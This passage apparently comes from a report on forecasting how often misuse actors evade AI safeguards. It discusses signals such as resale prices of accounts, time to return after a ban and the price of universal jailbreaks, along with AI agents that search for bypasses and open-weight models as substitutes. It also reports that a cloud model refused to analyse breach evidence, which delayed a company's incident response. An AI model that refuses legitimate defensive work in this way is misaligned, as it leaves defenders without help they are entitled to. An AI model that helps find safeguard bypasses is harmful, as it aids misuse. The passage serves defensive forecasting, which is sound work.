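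Forecasts of evasion are the hardest to score because misuse actors are few, the authorities keep most cases secret, and somebody who always forecasts no evasion will nearly always be right. Tests can supply some of the missing evidence. A company could pay novices with no jailbreaking experience to attempt harmless stand-ins for the dangerous requests, and forecast how many would succeed within 300 hours. This would measure whether novices can evade the filter, but not whether somebody with a real motive would make the effort.

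### Signals that should change a forecast

Most of these inputs change from month to month. *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025) reports that the underground market in illicit AI tools had matured by late 2025, so forecasters can find some of the evidence in what that market sells. A forecaster should watch the following.

- The resale price of an account, divided by the number of days it works. A rise suggests that bans are working, unless demand has risen too.
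- The time between a ban and the same user's return. If it shrinks from weeks to hours, the user has probably prepared spare accounts.
- Traffic moving to weaker or older models after a new filter. This shows attackers settling for less, and honest customers doing the same.
- The share of refused users who rephrase and then get help. It is the most direct measure of how well excuses work.
- The asking price of a universal jailbreak. A price that novices can afford should raise the forecast for lone attackers immediately.
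- The release of an open-weight model that matches the protected one at the task in question.

Several signals that change together are better evidence than one. For example, if account prices double but users return as fast as before, buyers are probably just paying more.

### If AI agents do the work of evasion

An attacker who can tell an AI agent to find a bypass needs neither skill nor patience. Tooling costs might then become too low to affect anyone's decision, and forecasts based on those costs would be useless.

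Agents have narrowed the gap between novices and experts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers among 832 banned accounts used about 16 techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. Some of those techniques, such as moving through a network after a break-in, used to require expertise. But these figures cover attacks on other people's computers, not attempts to evade Claude's safeguards.

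In the model by Majumdar and Chavan, a tenfold fall in the cost of searching makes deterrence ten times harder. The defender in the example would have to cut the product of its average time to find a weakness and its average time to repair one from 25 to 2.5. It could do that by making each about three times as fast, which is possible if its own agents improve as well. When searching costs very little, spending on quick repair is the better choice in the model, because many attackers will get in whatever the defender does.

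If agents make it easier to find a bypass, the other inputs don't change. An agent still needs accounts, and whoever runs it can still lose them or go to prison. Doubling the cost of engineers did not change the rival laboratory's choice, so reducing that cost to zero would not change it either. The lone attacker's forecast is far more sensitive to easier searching, because the work of finding a bypass was his main obstacle. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the strongest models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, so a company cannot count on a bypass to make the answers worse.

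### If open-weight models make evasion unnecessary

Misuse actors don't need to evade safeguards if a free model without them can do the job. *The story behind the intelligence*, a Cisco Talos newsletter, argues that attackers already use unconstrained models freely, while refusals slow down defenders. When the AI company Hugging Face was breached in July 2026, its main cloud model refused to analyse the evidence, which delayed the company's response.

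Attackers in the exposed chat logs mostly used closed models, Axios reported. But Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that the logs came from computers running programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, most of which use closed models by default. Criminals who run an open model with other software would rarely appear in them. The logs therefore show that plenty of attackers still find closed models worth using, but not what share of all attackers do.

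Open models affect a forecast because misuse actors can switch to them instead of evading safeguards. In the scam example, switching would be the better choice if an open model netted $160 instead of $90. The probability of evasion would then fall, and the company might wrongly credit its refusals for the drop. Anyone scoring such a forecast should therefore record what the best open model could do at the time.

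AISI found that open models matched the hacking ability of closed ones after four to seven months. A year-long forecast about hacking requires guessing what several unreleased models will be able to do, so forecasts of three to six months are more sensible.

### If attackers and defenders read the forecast

A company that publishes an 80 percent forecast of evasion will probably respond to it. If the company tightens its account checks and evasion falls as a result, the forecast will score badly even though it was useful. Forecasters can avoid this by making the forecast conditional, for instance on the company leaving its account checks unchanged, and cancelling it if the condition isn't met.

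Attackers may also read a published forecast, and a detailed estimate of what a bypass costs and earns would show them which safeguards are worth attacking. A company could give the full forecast to an outside evaluator before the forecast period starts and publish it only after the period ends. The evaluator's dated copy would prove that nobody had changed the forecast since, and attackers would learn only about conditions that had already passed.

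However, secrecy can weaken deterrence. In the Stackelberg model, the attacker gives up because he can see how quickly the defender finds and repairs weaknesses. British adverts about DDoS attacks also seem to have discouraged customers without making arrest any more likely. A company that usually closes bypasses within days could deter attackers by publishing its repair times, even if it keeps its forecasts secret.
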